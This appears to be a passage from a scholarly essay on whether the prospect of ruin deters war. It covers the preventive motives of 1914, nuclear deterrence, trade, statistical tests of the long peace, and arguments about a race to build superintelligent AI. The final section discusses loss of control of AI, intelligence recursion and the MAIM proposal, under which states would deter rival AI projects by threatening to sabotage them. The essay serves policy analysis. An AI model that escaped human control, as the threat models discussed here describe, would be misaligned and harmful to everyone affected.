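Even two governments that know everything about each other may fight if the balance of power is changing. Suppose two states are disputing something worth 100. The stronger one would win 60 of it, on average, in a war today, but only 40 in three years because its rival is growing. The rival can promise not to take advantage of its future strength, but nobody can enforce the promise.

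If war costs each side 5, the declining state can expect 60 − 5 = 55 from fighting now. If it waits, its rival can expect 60 − 5 = 55 from fighting in three years and will not accept less, so the declining state can keep at most 45. It therefore does better by fighting now. The table repeats the calculation for higher costs. In the last column, the lower figure is what the declining state could expect from a war in three years, and the higher figure is the most its rival would concede to avoid that war.

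| Cost of war to each side | Declining state's return from fighting now | What it can expect if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 35 to 45 |
| 15 | 45 | 25 to 55 |
| 25 | 35 | 15 to 65 |

At a cost of 15, waiting can yield as much as 55, so the declining state will wait if it expects the rival to leave it more than 45. But the rival may offer less. If the two settled at the middle of the range, the declining state would get 40 and would still prefer to fight now. At a cost of 25, settling at the middle is enough to keep the peace.

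Powell's general condition is that bargaining is sure to fail when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides together save by not fighting. In this example the shift is 20. If each side saves 5 by not fighting, the total is only 10, so there is war. If each saves 15, the total is 30, and peace becomes possible. The example leaves out any concessions the rival might make during the three years, which would make waiting more attractive. But it shows why a forecast of ruin alone cannot settle whether there will be a war, since the prospect of ruin deters a government only when it outweighs the decline that the government fears.

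Fearon stresses that the declining state in this example fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, even if it expects no attack. In the 1914 case, a stronger Russia might never have invaded Germany, but it could have backed the Slav states of the Balkans more boldly and so endangered Austria-Hungary, which had millions of Slav subjects. Russia had good reason to promise restraint if doing so would have prevented an attack while it was still weak, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

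### Berlin, Vienna and St Petersburg

The German General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be too strong for Germany to have much prospect of victory. From about 1910, German intelligence reports had shown that Russia could mobilise faster than the war plan assumed. In December 1912, according to 1914-1918-online, Moltke said of a future war, "the sooner, the better". Civilians shared the fear. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, quotes a remark, usually credited to Bethmann, that there was no point in planting trees on an estate near Berlin because "in a few years the Russians would be here anyway".

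Scholars dispute whether the fear was reasonable. Stephen Schuker, another contributor to the forum, points out that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed, and he objects to calling a war preventive when the threat was vague and its timing indefinite. Jervis replies that the fears do not look unreasonable to a student of international relations. Fearon's argument partly supports Jervis, because a stronger Russia would have had more influence whatever its intentions. Schuker's objection still bears on how far Germany would have declined. Germany had the strongest economy on the continent, and its leaders risked it on a guess about the Russian army of 1917.

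Fearon does not think the preventive motive caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria-Hungary punish Serbia. The fear of decline made them more willing to gamble. Copeland, in the same forum, argues instead that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one, because this might be its last good chance to fight. The diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's adviser, fits Fearon's reading better. In the entry for 8 July, Bethmann expects that Germany could win a war that began in the east, and that if the Tsar backed down, the Entente might split. Historians suspect Riezler rewrote his entries for that month, so the entry is not conclusive.

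Vienna faced a commitment problem of its own with Serbia. In March 1909, at the end of the Bosnian crisis, Serbia had formally promised to live with Austria-Hungary as a good neighbour. In its ultimatum of 1914, Austria-Hungary quoted that promise and accused Serbia of breaking it. It also demanded that its officials take part in the investigation inside Serbia, which would have let Vienna check whether Serbia was keeping its word. This was the one demand that Serbia flatly refused, because accepting it would have meant giving up part of its independence. The two sides had trouble agreeing on terms because the terms had to be enforceable.

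Russia had more reason to wait than the other powers because it was the one growing stronger, and its ministers knew this. When they met on 24 July, the agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein, conceded that rearmament was incomplete, but he argued that years of caution had failed to satisfy Germany and Austria-Hungary and that a firm stand offered the best hope of peace. Fearon describes this kind of reasoning in general terms, arguing that a government may risk a costly war because giving way would invite further demands.

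Serbia also mattered to the military balance. In a war with Russia, Austria-Hungary would have to leave a large force in the south to guard against the Serbian army. If it crushed Serbia first, it could send those troops east. Fearon and Powell both studied bargaining over things that are themselves sources of strength. Small concessions that shift the balance gradually need not lead to war, because each side can adjust to them, but a single concession that shifts it sharply can. Powell calculates that if war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, a jump of about eleven percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to make fighting certain between patient states. Nobody can say whether losing Serbia would have changed Russia's chances by that much, but losing an ally all at once is closer to a sharp shift than to a gradual one.

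Jack Snyder, in *Better Now Than Later* (2014), finds that all the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment to fight, although it cannot have been the best year for both Germany and Russia if Germany was declining relative to Russia. He takes this as a sign of the limits of bargaining theory. Trachtenberg also sees preventive thinking in France and Russia. Schuker answers that in those countries this thinking was mostly confined to soldiers, who had little power over policy, and Copeland argues that both countries mobilised only because they believed war was days away. The political scientist Jack Levy questioned Snyder's premise in their exchange, *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (Snyder and Levy, 2015).

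According to SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, Snyder argues that worries about allies and domestic politics shaped each power's calculations. Worries about allies can make the same quarrel look well timed to both sides. Germany could rely on Austria-Hungary most fully in a dispute over Serbia, since that was Austria-Hungary's own affair, and France could rely on Russia in the same dispute for the same kind of reason. Neither could be sure that its ally would fight as hard over Morocco or Alsace. A power that abandoned its ally in July might also have had to face the next crisis alone, so fear of future weakness became a reason to support an ally's quarrel now.

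Powell also describes how a state may fight because deterring its rival year after year costs more than one war to remove the threat. By Bloch's figures, governments spent £250 million a year preparing for war, so six years of armed peace cost about as much as maintaining the soldiers of the five continental powers through one year of war, before the other expenses of fighting. Bloch wanted these costs to persuade governments to stop arming, but a government that expected to win within months could have seen them as a reason to fight soon. There is little sign that anybody in July 1914 reasoned in quite this way, but Germany had paid for its 1913 army increase partly with a special tax on wealth, which it could not easily have repeated.

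### Did leaders expect a short war?

All these calculations depend on how much harm leaders expected a war to do, and in the older view they badly underestimated it. Van Evera argues that a "cult of the offensive" had taken hold in Europe before 1914. Soldiers and civilians believed that the attacker had the advantage and that the next war would be a "brief storm". Under its 1913 regulations, the French army was to recognise no law but the offensive. Snyder traced offensive plans partly to the interests of armies, which expected attacking to settle a war quickly and give them more freedom from politicians.

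A belief in the offensive is dangerous because it leads each state to expect a gain from striking first. Suppose each of two states would win 60 of the 100 at stake if it attacked first and only 40 if the other did. If each side would also lose 5 by fighting, both can expect 55 from a surprise attack, and no peaceful division of the 100 gives both that much. Fearon doubts that leaders in 1914 thought in such extreme terms, because their countries had lived in peace with the same weapons for years, and leaders did not worry about the advantage of moving first until late in the crisis. He accepts that belief in this advantage narrowed the range of settlements both sides would prefer to war, so that only a few threatening moves were needed to commit them to fighting.

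More recent research has challenged the idea that German planners expected a short war. The historian Stig Förster argued in the 1990s that the General Staff had largely stopped believing in one well before 1914, and Holger Herwig later reached a similar conclusion. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, drew on this work to argue that German leaders went to war to dominate the continent, knowing that the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. Snyder disagreed in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008).

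The German evidence is mixed because German military thinkers disagreed about how long a war would last. According to 1914-1918-online, Schlieffen, who ran the General Staff until the end of 1905, was convinced that Germany could beat France within weeks, while leading military writers such as Colmar von der Goltz expected a long war. Moltke came to expect one too and wanted to build up long-term stocks, but the War Ministry prevented him. Nearly everyone agreed that the war would be terribly destructive and that Germany must attack, and Moltke's pessimism did not lead him to a defensive plan.

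In a 1909 article, Schlieffen wrote that a long war was impossible for nations that lived by trade and industry, and that an army of millions cost too much to keep in the field for years. Bloch had said nearly the same thing and inferred that governments should not fight, but Schlieffen inferred that they should win quickly. The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014) explains that he and his followers believed Germany had to fight a short war because it was not rich enough for a long one, especially if Britain joined its enemies. The War Ministry thought modern economies were so sensitive that whoever lost the opening battles would give up. The belief in economic fragility, which Angell shared, thus made war look shorter and therefore cheaper.

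The hope of a short war could influence even a leader who was not certain of one. In the earlier example, suppose that each side would lose 5 in a short war and 35 in a long one. A leader who puts the chance of a short war at nine in ten expects each side to lose 8. He will fight now, because peace would save the two sides only 16 between them, less than the shift in power of 20. If he puts the chance at two in three, the expected loss rises to 15 each, or 30 between them, and peace becomes possible. Lieber argues persuasively that many German soldiers knew how bad the war might be, but they could still have hoped that the first offensive would succeed. Without that hope, it is hard to explain why Germany failed to store food and raw materials for a long war.

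If soldiers had accepted Bloch's view of trenches, it might have done more to prevent war than the prospect of ruin. Ruin makes war less attractive, but a strong defence also makes a rival's growth less frightening. If a hundred men in a trench could stop four hundred, Germany could have held its eastern frontier against a much larger Russian army and would have had less reason to strike before 1917. Fearon's model gives the same result, because an advantage for the defender widens the range of settlements that both sides will keep. A strong defence would have done less to reassure Austria-Hungary's leaders, who feared unrest among their own subjects at least as much as invasion.

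### Leaders who expected ruin

Several of the leaders who made the decisions of 1914 gave warnings much like Bloch's. On 23 July, hours before Serbia received the ultimatum, Grey told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that a war among four great powers would bring a complete collapse of European credit and industry, and conditions worse than in 1848, the year of revolutions. In early June Bethmann had said that a world war would strengthen the Social Democrats and bring down many thrones. Moltke wrote at the end of July that the war would destroy the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades. Bethmann and Moltke went ahead nonetheless. Schuker, in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, concludes that German leaders took steps they knew could destroy civilisation.

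Fatalism is part of the explanation. 1914-1918-online describes a growing conviction in the General Staff that war was bound to come. Anyone who believes this is choosing between war now and war later, rather than between war and peace, so the losses from war count equally against both options. In the earlier example, fighting now yields 60 and fighting later yields 40, each minus the losses from war, so fighting now is better by 20 however ruinous war may be. Bethmann defended himself in similar terms in 1918. He admitted that it had been, in a sense, a preventive war, but said that it would otherwise have come two years later and under worse conditions.

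Bloch had noticed the same habit of mind in the 1890s. When Stead asked whether Europe's rulers had never considered how they would feed their people in a war, Bloch compared them to people who know they will die and prefer not to think about it. He said that once they thought war unavoidable, they "shut their eyes to its consequences". He cited Burdeau's inquiry into the French bread supply, which the government suspended indefinitely, in deference to the army, almost as soon as it began.

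Bloch gave Stead no documents for this story, and it does not show that the French expected a quick victory. They may have thought that the question was a military secret, or that asking it in public would cause alarm. In Germany a soldier, Moltke, wanted more stocks and a ministry refused. But both governments went into the war without a serious answer to the question that Bloch said would decide the result.

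Leaders also did not suffer most of the war's harm themselves. A ruler who feels only a fifth of the harm a war does to the country will decide as though the rest did not exist. Conscripts had no say in the decision. The German parliament voted on war credits on 4 August, three days after the declaration of war on Russia, and by then the government had persuaded most Social Democrats that Russia was the aggressor. That same day the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, said that even if Germany perished in the war, it had been beautiful. Not every minister felt this way, however, and rulers had a good deal to lose. The Bolsheviks shot the Tsar in 1918, and the Kaiser and the Austro-Hungarian emperor lost their thrones. Bethmann had foreseen something of the kind, so indifference to the harm cannot be the whole explanation.

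The war also continued for four years after its ruinous course had become obvious. On 18 November 1914 Falkenhayn, who had replaced Moltke, told Bethmann that Germany could not defeat Russia, France and Britain as long as they stayed together. Powell considers long wars a weakness in explanations based on hidden information, because each side usually learns what the other can do within a few years of fighting. Of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, only 13 lasted three years or more. A commitment problem explains a long war better. Neither side trusted the other to leave it in peace after a compromise, so each kept trying to win a position that it could defend without having to trust the other.

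### What remains of Bloch's and Angell's reasoning

The case for Bloch and Angell is strongest if the war was a mistake. If Berlin would have held back had it known that Russia and Britain would fight, or that the first offensive would fail, then the prospect of ruin does deter leaders who foresee it. Bloch's proposal for a committee of experts at The Hague was a sensible way to correct false ideas about trench warfare and food supplies, but no expert could have told Bethmann whether Sazonov was bluffing.

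The preventive motive is a more serious problem for Bloch's and Angell's arguments, although it does not contradict most of their facts. Even if war ruins the victor, as Bloch said, and brings no profit, as Angell said, a government may still fight because it expects its position to worsen if peace continues. It could have this motive without believing in conquest, a belief Angell hoped governments would give up. If the Germans had been sure that Russia wanted none of their territory, the two empires would still have disagreed about the Balkans, where Russia could have used its greater strength without conquering anybody.

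Fatalism undermines the argument from ruin most completely, because people who believe war is inevitable see no way to avoid it, however disastrous it would be. It is also the belief that a better argument might have changed. Europe's powers had settled one crisis after another for forty-three years, which was good evidence that war was not inevitable.

Lieber's account leaves the least hope that warnings of ruin could have prevented the war. If German leaders accepted a long and bloody war in order to dominate Europe, they had heard the warning and decided that domination was worth it. The record of July 1914 better fits a less deliberate decision. Bethmann took a large risk of a war he dreaded because he feared Russia's growth and thought Russia might back down. The expected destruction did influence him, and it helps explain why he hoped to keep the war local, but he did not think it outweighed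 what Germany would lose by doing nothing.

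## Nuclear weapons and trade after 1945 as later tests of both arguments

In July 1914 Bethmann could still hope for a local war or a quick victory. In 1945 the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own. No two great powers have fought a general war since. Most of Europe, where Angell's argument applied best, has also become a single market. Bloch and Angell may therefore have been right about the effects of weapons and trade, but too early in predicting them.

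### What nuclear weapons changed

In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz contrasted the logic of conventional and nuclear weapons and called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace". Later, in *The National Interest*'s "Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?", he argued against abolishing them, saying that conventional deterrence had failed repeatedly throughout history.

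In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, Jervis (1988) argues that a state can win a war by ending up either better off than it was before or better off than if it had given way. Britain and France came out of the Second World War no better off than before, but far better off than they would have been under the Nazis, so it made sense to fight. Bethmann similarly compared war with decline in 1914. In an all-out nuclear war neither side could win in either sense, because any concession would be better than the result. A conventional war also does its damage slowly, so a government can start one hoping to make peace if the losses become intolerable, but a nuclear war might leave no time for that.

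Comparing the two cases suggests five conditions under which destructiveness restrains governments.

| Condition | Europe in July 1914 | Two states with secure nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| A full war is certain to bring ruin | Germany could hope for a quick victory | Neither side can protect itself |
| The ruin comes fast | It took four years | It could take hours |
| Leaders can see it in advance | Soldiers disagreed about how long a war would last | Hiroshima and later tests showed what the bombs do |
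| It falls on those who decide | Conscripts suffered first | Capitals are targets |
| Striking first offers no escape | The German plan depended on seizing Liège at once | Enough weapons survive to retaliate |

The last condition depends on how a state deploys its weapons. If a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of a force of 1,000 warheads, the victim still has 50, enough to wreck 50 cities. If all the warheads sit at a few airfields, the attacker might destroy every one, so each side has a reason to shoot first. States therefore put missiles in submarines. A secure force also weakens the motive for preventive war, because a rival's growing army matters less to a state that could still destroy the rival. But the motive is strong while the rival has no secure force. When the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, many American policymakers thought a nuclear war winnable, and some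 thought it desirable. Most came to accept coexistence during the Korean War or just after it, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel summarise his work in *After the Hemoclysm*.

The political scientist John Mueller doubts that nuclear weapons were needed to prevent a third world war, because he thinks the first two had already taught modern states to avoid another. He compared nuclear war to a jump from the fiftieth floor and conventional war to a jump from the fifth, and said that anyone who finds life even minimally satisfying will avoid both. Jervis answers that most Germans and Japanese survived the Second World War and many went on to prosper, while the Soviet Union emerged much more powerful. Without nuclear weapons, he argues, governments would keep looking for ways to win without heavy losses, like those Germany found in 1940 and Israel found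 in 1967. Wirtz (2018) makes the related point that the outcome of a conventional war is extraordinarily hard to estimate beforehand.

Jervis's argument is stronger, since Europe's leaders had been warned before 1914 that a great-power war would be ruinous and fought one anyway. Mueller can reply that they had not yet experienced such a war. But even the ruin a nuclear war would bring has not always been clear to officials. Jervis quotes a secret White House memorandum of 1972 that called for enough forces to leave the United States in better shape than the Soviet Union after a nuclear war.

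### Near misses and smaller wars

Leaders can want peace and still lose control of events. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Soviet territory. President Kennedy remarked, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word." In September 1983 the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

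The long peace could be due to luck. If the chance of a general war had been 1 per cent every year since the Korean War ended in 1953, the world would still have had a 48 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one (0.99⁷³ ≈ 0.48). At 2 per cent a year, the chance would have been 23 per cent. Either annual risk would be alarming, because such a war might kill hundreds of millions of people.

Nuclear weapons have also failed to stop smaller wars. A threat to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, so two states that feel safe from all-out war may fight more freely below that level. Glenn Snyder called this the stability-instability paradox. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their common border in 1969. Syria attacked Israeli forces on the Golan Heights in 1973, although Israel was widely thought to have nuclear weapons. India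 and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and exchanged air and missile strikes in 2025.

Jervis replies that even a small clash could escalate when neither side wants it to, and that this risk makes leaders cautious in minor disputes too. He is probably right about the caution, but nuclear weapons restrain small wars only as far as leaders believe a clash could get out of control, and sometimes one does. A full nuclear war would almost certainly be ruinous, but nobody knows how likely a border skirmish is to become one.

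### European integration and Russian gas

Western Europe is the best case for Angell. On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority, so that war between the two countries would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Six states signed a treaty to do this in 1951. Steelmakers could then buy ore and coal across national borders on equal terms, and each government could see what the others' heavy industry was producing. Voters in the Saar, a German coal district that France had controlled since the war, rejected a plan for separate status in 1955, and the district joined West Germany in 1957. France settled for deliveries of coal and a canal on the Moselle, in line with Angell's longstanding argument that a country could buy what it needed without owning the land.

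But much besides trade helped keep the peace between France and West Germany. In 1950 foreign troops still occupied West Germany, the United States protected both countries, and both feared the Soviet Union. Integration was at least as much a result of peace as a cause of it. Better evidence for the effect of trade came after 1991, when the Soviet threat had gone and most American troops went home, yet France and Germany did not begin to arm against each other. By then they had also been democracies and allies for decades, so trade was only part of the reason. Schuman's plan also went beyond Angell's reliance on persuading people that conquest was futile, by creating institutions that made it harder for either country to prepare for war in secret.

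No such institutions supported Russia's trade with Europe. In 2021 the European Union bought about 45 per cent of its imported gas from Russia, and Europe was by far Russia's largest gas customer. German governments had long hoped that this trade would moderate Russian policy, but Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

Russia's stated demands had little to do with markets. Averre (2026), in *Putin's Ukraine peace plan*, describes the draft treaties that Moscow published in December 2021, which would have permanently barred Ukraine from NATO and rolled back the alliance's deployments in eastern Europe. Angell's argument gave little reason for restraint to a government that put such aims above its income. Ukraine was also not one of Russia's best customers, since trade between them had already shrunk after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Europe's dependence on Russian gas may even have encouraged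 the Kremlin to expect a weak response, much as Germany hoped in 1914 that commerce would keep Britain neutral.

The trade did not stop at once either. Russian gas crossed Ukraine by pipeline until the end of 2024, and Russia paid Ukraine for the transit. Russia also sold more of its oil to India and China, which fits Gowa and Hicks's argument that trade deters a state less when it can find other partners.

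Angell's argument that conquest is unprofitable has held up better. By November 2026 Putin was demanding all of four Ukrainian regions, including land his army had failed to take. Cecire (2026), in *Russia is Still Fighting its War Against Ukraine*, judges Russia's demands structurally unachievable after almost five years of fighting. Bloch would have recognised both the trenches and the initial hope of a quick victory.

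The wider statistical evidence on trade remains mixed. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* reran an earlier study of trade ties and militarised disputes, counting only wars, and found no clear effect. Wars are so rare that a modest effect would be hard to detect.

### Is conquest returning?

Conquest became less common after 1945, and scholars disagree about why. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, attributes the decline mainly to a norm against taking territory by force. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that this norm is breaking down, and that other powers may be tempted to seize territory if Russia keeps Ukrainian land and wins recognition for it.

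Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, thinks the norm explains much less. Attempts to conquer whole countries became rare, but attempts to seize small areas continued, often in places with few people and no garrison. The attacker takes the land quickly and bets that the victim will not go to war over it. If the norm were at work, small seizures should have declined too. Altman concludes that large conquests declined because states have been avoiding war. His recent book covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024 and, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), often traces them to national image, domestic politics and ambitious officers. Proof that conquest loses money would do little to discourage attempts made for those reasons.

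Schultz (2025), in *The Future of Territorial Order*, is less alarmed. He estimates that 80 per cent of neighbouring pairs of states either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 24 pairs, about 7 per cent, have a live dispute in which either side has threatened or used force in the past two decades, though these include some of the most dangerous disputes in the world. Long-standing borders tend to stay settled because people on both sides come to rely on them. Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2026), in *The Return of Nationalist Geopolitics*, blame the recent rise in conflict more on nationalism than on great-power rivalry.

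### Could the long peace be chance?

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset has tested whether the period since the Second World War is unusual at all. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used the Correlates of War data, a standard list that gives 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He built on the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and pacifist, who thought that wars break out at random at a steady average rate and that their sizes follow a power law:

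Pr(*x*) ∝ *x*^(−α)

Here *x* is the number of battle deaths. Clauset estimated α at 1.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 deaths. At that value, wars above any given size are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that size. Very large wars are therefore rare, but far less rare than they would be if war sizes followed a bell curve, and we can learn little about the risk of a huge war from a long run of small ones.

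He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 of these from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. The test then ran as follows:

1. Keep the 95 dates on which wars began.
2. Give each war a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes, so that nothing changes in 1945.
3. Repeat this many times, and count the histories that contain a calm of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars.

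About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained such a calm. Clauset calculated that the postwar pattern would have to last about another hundred years before it differed clearly from chance. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter, and Russia's war in Ukraine has already passed his threshold for a large war. The same model gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war at least as deadly for soldiers as the Second World War.

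The 62 per cent is the chance of finding a calm somewhere in 181 years, which is the right figure for anyone who noticed the pattern only afterwards. But Hiroshima gave people a reason to expect a change in 1945, so one can also fix that date in advance and test only the wars that followed. The same data include 38 wars between states after 1945. If each had a one-in-four chance of being large, the chance of five or fewer large ones would be about 6 per cent, close to the 5 per cent threshold at which researchers conventionally reject chance as an explanation.

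Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, reached similar conclusions from the same source. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports that he found no long-term decline in how often wars start or how deadly they become, apart from a drop in new wars at the end of the Cold War. He estimated that a war that passes 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2 per cent chance of becoming as devastating to its combatants as the First World War. Assuming fifty wars a century, he estimated a 13 per cent chance that one would kill more than 1 per cent of the world's population in battle. He also found that international orders, such as the Western alliance, keep peace among their members but make war with rival orders more likely.

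*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examined yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and found that fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier in the following year as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to subside, but the risk of escalation persisted in wars between states. This weakens the case for relying on a war staying limited, although the sample included only 22 wars between states.

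Critics have disputed both Clauset's data and his inference. In *On the Decline of War*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) measured deaths per head of world population, moved the break to 1950 and added civil wars. With these changes, they rejected the hypothesis of no change. They also noted that Clauset's data would fit a world in which wars with over five million battle deaths had become almost impossible, so his result is weak evidence that the danger is the same as before. With Fagan, they later pointed out that the Correlates of War list includes early wars only between states that Britain or France recognised. It has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. A newer list of 252 conventional wars since 1800 shows a steep fall in new wars after 1950.

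### Which cases to count

None of these tests isolates nuclear deterrence, because most wars on the lists involved at most one great power. The verdict on Bloch and Angell depends heavily on which cases count. Restraint failed in July 1914, but the powers had come through at least seven earlier crises since 1893, from Siam to the Balkan Wars, without fighting one another. Counting those seven, restraint failed once in eight crises. Even if restraint has a seven-in-eight chance of holding in each crisis, it has only about a one-in-three chance of holding through eight.

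No general war has occurred in the nuclear era, but how impressive that is depends on the earlier period used for comparison. The table shows the chance of 73 years without a great-power war, from 1953 to 2026, if the earlier rate had continued.

| Earlier wars counted | Rate per year | Chance of 73 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Two general wars, 1815–1945 | 1.5% | 32% |
| Two general wars, 1871–1945 | 2.7% | 14% |
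| Seven wars between great powers, general or not, 1815–1945 | 5.4% | 2% |

The seven wars are the two world wars, the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, and the Russo-Japanese War. By that count, the rate of great-power war almost certainly fell after 1945. But Chinese and American troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953. If China was already a great power, there has been one such war in the 81 years since 1945, and the chance of so few at the old rate is about 6 per cent. China had no nuclear weapons at the time, so the Korean War does not count against Waltz's argument.

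The figures also cannot show what caused the change, because nuclear weapons, American alliances, freer trade and the memory of two world wars all came within a few years of one another. The argument that nuclear weapons prevented great-power war therefore rests largely on how leaders behaved in confrontations such as the Cuban missile crisis, where fear of escalation is well documented.

### Westad's analogy with the years before 1914

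The historian Odd Arne Westad thinks the present looks more like the decades before 1914 than like the Cold War. The Globalist's *2026 Looks Awfully Like 1914* (2026) summarises his book *The Coming Storm*. He argues that China is challenging the United States as Germany once challenged Britain, that several powers are competing, and that the leading trading nation has turned to tariffs. He considers Taiwan the most likely cause of a war between China and the United States. He also reports talk in Beijing that China may now be at the peak of its relative influence, which would give it a reason to act soon. Westad grants that today's leaders have nuclear weapons, the United Nations and the example of 1914.

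Pearson's *Warning Without Remedy*, a reply from the left, accepts much of Westad's comparison with 1914 but faults the forecasts. Westad expected a conflict in the Middle East to draw in several great powers, yet China and Russia stayed out when the United States joined Israel's attack on Iran. Pearson also finds Westad's treatment of nuclear weapons underdeveloped. Law & Liberty's *Are We Back to 1914?* is harsher and calls the analogy muddled.

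Westad's case is weakest where he notes that war still came despite Alfred Nobel's hope that dynamite would end it. Unlike nuclear weapons, dynamite could not destroy a country in an afternoon, and an army that used it first might win. His case is stronger on Taiwan, because a war there could begin as a limited war, with each side counting on the other to keep it limited. He suggests that Washington declare it will never support Taiwanese independence, and that Beijing promise not to use force unless the island declares independence. Each government would then have to trust the other to keep its word as the balance of power shifted, which Germany was unwilling to do with Russia in 1914.

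## The argument that AI is too destructive for states to fight or race over

Waltz thought nuclear weapons kept the peace because any government could see what a nuclear war would do. Some writers expect advanced AI to restrain governments in a similar way. They mostly mean superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Some argue that no rational government would race to build a system that could destroy it. Others argue that rivals would sabotage any state that tried to dominate the world through AI, and that knowing this will stop states from trying.

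### Why a government might refuse to race

In a 2024 essay the physicist Max Tegmark called the contest between the United States and China a "suicide race", because nobody knows how to control what the winner would build. On this view each government has a selfish reason to restrain its own companies, whatever the other does. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, made a similar case in *Time* in 2023. She compared the competitors to people on thin ice with riches on the far bank. They can all get across if they walk carefully, but if one sprints, the ice may break under everyone.

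Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts part of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build such AI first.

Bloch told Stead that no nation willingly commits suicide. That reasoning fails if leaders think defeat would be nearly as bad as suicide. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a serious risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

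A simple example shows how much depends on this fear. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and a disaster that destroys everyone at 0, and values a rival's victory at *L*. If it holds back while the rival races, the risk of disaster is 5 per cent, and otherwise the rival wins. If both race, each is equally likely to win, but their haste raises the risk to *p*. Racing is then the better choice whenever

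(1 − *p*)(100 + *L*)/2 > 0.95*L*

| Value of a rival's victory (*L*) | Racing is better if the risk of disaster is below |
|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as the disaster) | 100% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 90 | 10% |

Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent. That risk is alarming, but it is too low to stop the race in any row of the table.

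Both governments might still prefer a shared halt. If each values a halt at 70 and a rival's victory at 20, and a race carries a 40 per cent risk of disaster, racing is worth only 36 to each. But a government that raced while the other kept its word could expect 95, so each has a reason to cheat. That reason disappears only if even a lone, unhurried project has more than a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Each government would then keep to the halt if it was sure the other would too. Tegmark's argument is therefore most persuasive to people who think the technology itself is extremely dangerous, and even then governments need a way to check on their rivals.

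### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They do not expect governments to hold back voluntarily. They reject a moratorium because nobody could verify it, and they think an American bid for a monopoly would provoke China. They propose deterrence instead, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which deliberately echoes the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their argument has four premises:

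1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, perhaps even disabling their nuclear deterrents. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too.
2. Rivals will understand this and watch one another's projects closely.
3. They can stop a project they fear, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.
4. A state that expects such an attack will not make the attempt.

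*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that governments make the threat of sabotage more orderly by agreeing on steps of escalation, discussing which activities would provoke an attack, and letting others inspect their data centres. The clearest warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise suggests that a standoff based on threats of sabotage may arise by default, and that states could make it more stable by improving their ability to monitor and stop rival projects.

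Unlike Cold War deterrence, which threatened retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens an attack to prevent something worse. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In 1914 terms, MAIM tries to keep the peace by using the motive for preventive war.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, doubt that the threat would deter anybody. They argue that a state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or a rival destroys it, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat should apply only to especially dangerous methods, such as recursion, so a state that gave those up could keep the rest of its AI industry. They add that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily to protect its project.

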